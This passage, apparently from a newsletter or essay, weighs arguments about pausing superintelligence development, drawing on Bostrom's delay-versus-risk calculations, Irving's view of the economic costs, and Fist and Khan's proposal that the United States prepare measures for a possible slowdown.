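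His calculation deliberately leaves out future generations. Anyone who gives them much weight would accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk, as Bostrom argued in 2003. The calculation also assumes that the choice is when to build superintelligence, but many benefits don't require it. Irving isn't very worried about the economic cost of a pause because society has years of learning to do with the models it already has. This argument works well for office software but less well for patients whose diseases today's AI can't cure. ModelTalk considers what an 18-month pause would mean for cancer treatments in its discussion of investor David Sacks's reply to Amodei.

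Fist and Khan think the United States should prepare now for a possible slowdown, with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. They would wait to decide whether to use those measures until AI is closer to automating its own development. Better security and verification would probably qualify, because they take a long time to build and a country that ended up not needing a pause would still have them.

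The first row of Bostrom's table should concern advocates of a pause as well as opponents. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, delay leads to 62 million deaths annually and achieves almost nothing. How fast the risk falls depends on how many safety researchers there are when the pause begins, and on whether they already have theories to test, logs to read and secure machines to work on.
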